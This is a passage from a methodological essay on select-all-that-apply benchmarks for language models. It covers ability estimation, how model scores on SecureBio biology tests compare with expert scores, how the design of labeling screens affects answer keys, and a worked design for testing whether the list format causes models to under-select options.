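They also estimated each model's ability using only its wrong answers. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all the information, compared with 0.979 for a ranking based only on whether answers were right or wrong. Some of this agreement arises because the full ranking uses the same answers. A public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies provides a better outside check. For 48 models, its ranking correlated at 0.920 with estimated ability and 0.866 with plain accuracy.

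The method needs a probability for every option, which the researchers took from the first token with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The results may not apply to models that reason first. It also doesn't carry over directly to select-all items, because the options compete for a total probability of 1. A select-all version could give every option its own probability of selection:

$$\log\frac{P_{jk}}{1-P_{jk}} = a_k\theta_j + c_k + \lambda_j$$

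The added term $\lambda_j$ would be high for a model that selects options readily and low for one that selects them sparingly. It could help separate over-selection and under-selection from ability, although the formula does not account for links between options.

### Comparing models with experts

Comparing a model with people is like running a survey that interviews some respondents by telephone and sends others a web form. Experts read questions on a screen and can get tired over a long test, while a model receives each question as a separate prompt. Even if both get the same answer options, part of the difference in their scores could come from how they took the test.

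Many researchers don't report enough to judge how models compare with people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model tests, counts 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that can read images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers report how many people took part, what resources those people had, and how their test differed from the model's. Educational testing has long had standards for keeping test conditions consistent. Machine learning has some standards for running tests, but *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for people, finds no widely adopted framework for developing and validating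 machine learning tests.

These details matter for biology tests from SecureBio, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Three of its tests use select-all questions, and in April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on them than every expert who had taken them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the later model also beat every expert on each of the knowledge tests.

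Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) explains that each question on these tests has four to ten statements and that the score is the exact-match rate. The table compares the scores of Beam and the two OpenAI models with reference scores for experts.

| Test | Experts | Beam | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 56.2% | about 60% |
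| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% | 52% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 64.7% | – |

The expert figures for molecular biology and human pathogens are slightly above the median expert's score. The virology scores for the experts and Beam cover 107 text-only questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 322 questions, some with images. The equal scores of Beam and GPT-5.5 therefore don't show that they are equally good at virology.

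Experts often answered only some of the questions. For molecular biology and human pathogens, SecureBio matched the questions to their expertise, which should have helped them. But a score based on a few questions is unreliable. On a fourth test, which had open answers, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert except one who had answered only two questions. The fairest comparison is between each expert's score and the model's score on the same questions.

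A difference in how people and models handle lists could change the size of the models' lead. Suppose an expert who considered every statement would get 52% of questions exactly right, and each question has four correct statements. If the expert overlooks each correct statement 20% of the time, the score falls to about

$$0.52 \times 0.8^4 = 0.21$$

That would explain the whole virology gap between Beam and the experts. We don't know whether the experts overlooked anything, and they may not have known the answers. But exact-match scoring is so strict that fairly few omissions could make a large difference.

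Skimming by experts can't explain why models get about half of the questions exactly right, when a random guess would be right about 1 time in 15 even with only four statements per question. Skimming also can't explain differences between models that answered the same questions in the same format.

Formatting can also lower a model's score in a way that wouldn't affect experts clicking boxes on a screen. The software that Reflection used showed models an answer template with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the letters. Some models copied the dollar sign, so the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring every model.

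### How people write the answer key

Over-selection and under-selection also depend on the answer key, which often comes from people who label texts or images. Eckman and colleagues argue that labeling is much like answering a web survey, so survey methods should guide it. They expect labelers to skip options, agree too readily with suggested answers and get less careful as they tire.

Their suggestions include testing the instructions on a few people first, randomizing the order of items, recording how long labelers spend on each screen, and mixing in items with known answers. Eckman (2025) also recommends writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level and fully documenting how researchers collected the labels.

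In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the design of the labeling screen affects the labels people give. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five designs and asked them to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each design covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Screen design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
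| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People used both labels least often when the labels shared a screen, as the survey research would predict. Some may have picked one label and moved on. Others may have treated the labels as alternatives because they saw them side by side. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. But in an earlier experiment they describe, people labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive with one screen and 34–35% with two.

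Eckman and colleagues present the experiment as a clear example of how survey findings can improve training data. However, the evidence that the data improved is weaker than the evidence that it changed. Models trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, but on one of two measures they were the best at predicting hate speech. The test labels also came from all five designs, four of which asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, which may have favored models trained on labels collected that way. Kern and colleagues found no clearly best design and suggest using several.

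If labelers overlook correct options in a select-all test, the answer key will omit them, and a model that selects them will appear to over-select. Eckman is also an author of both SATA-Bench and the labeling experiment, so these works don't provide fully independent support for the survey approach.

### A worked split-format test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the list format makes a model leave out correct options in SATA-Bench. The researcher picks 400 questions at random, with some from each of the six sources, and gives the model each question in four versions.

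| Version | Options shown | Answer required | Prompts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | All | Letters of the correct options | 1 |
| Yes/no together | All | Yes or no for every option | 1 |
| Yes/no in turn | All | Yes or no for one option | 9.4 on average |
| Yes/no alone | One | Yes or no for that option | 9.4 on average |

The second version requires an explicit answer for every option, the third gives each option its own prompt, and the fourth hides the other options. Comparing each version with the one before it shows the effect of each change. The rest of the wording should stay the same and not hint at how many options are correct. Each question should keep the same randomly chosen option order in all four versions.

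Running the list version twice shows how much the answers vary by chance. Including this repeat, the test needs about 8,700 prompts. The researcher should also record how much the model reasons, because separate prompts give it more room to reason. If separate prompts help, rerunning the list with a higher reasoning limit can show whether the extra reasoning was the cause.

If the change in the number of options selected between two versions has a standard deviation of 1.5 per question, 400 questions can measure the average change to within about 0.15 options. But a higher count could mean that the model had been skipping options or that it became more lenient. To tell these apart, the researcher can calculate the share of correct options selected, $H$, and the share of wrong options selected, $F$, and combine them:

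$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model better separates correct options from wrong ones. If the model only becomes more lenient, $H$ and $F$ both rise but $d'$ stays about the same.

Suppose a model selects 90% of the correct options it considers and 9% of the wrong ones, but skips one in nine options when they appear in a list. In list form, it then selects 80% of the correct options and 8% of the wrong ones. The table compares this list result with two possible yes/no results, using SATA-Bench's averages of 3.55 correct and 5.85 wrong options.

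| Result | Correct options selected | Wrong options selected | Count difference | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 80% | 8% | −0.24 | 2.25 |
| Yes/no, nothing skipped | 90% | 9% | +0.17 | 2.62 |
| Yes/no, more lenient | 90% | 18% | +0.70 | 2.20 |

The model says yes to the same share of correct options in both yes/no results, but only the first result fits the idea that the list made the model skip some correct options. The measure is approximate because it combines easy and hard questions. To check whether the model tends to say yes regardless of the option, the researcher could ask, for a random half of the questions, whether each option is incorrect.

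The same test can include experts. Each expert would answer a random half of their questions as lists and the other half in the "yes/no together" version, so nobody sees a question twice. The researcher would then score the model on the same questions.

Suppose the model's exact match rises from 52% with lists to 55% with yes/no questions, while the experts' rises from 21% to 35%. The model's lead would shrink from 31 points to 20, so about a third of its original lead would depend on the list format. If both scores rose by the same amount, the lead would not depend on the format.
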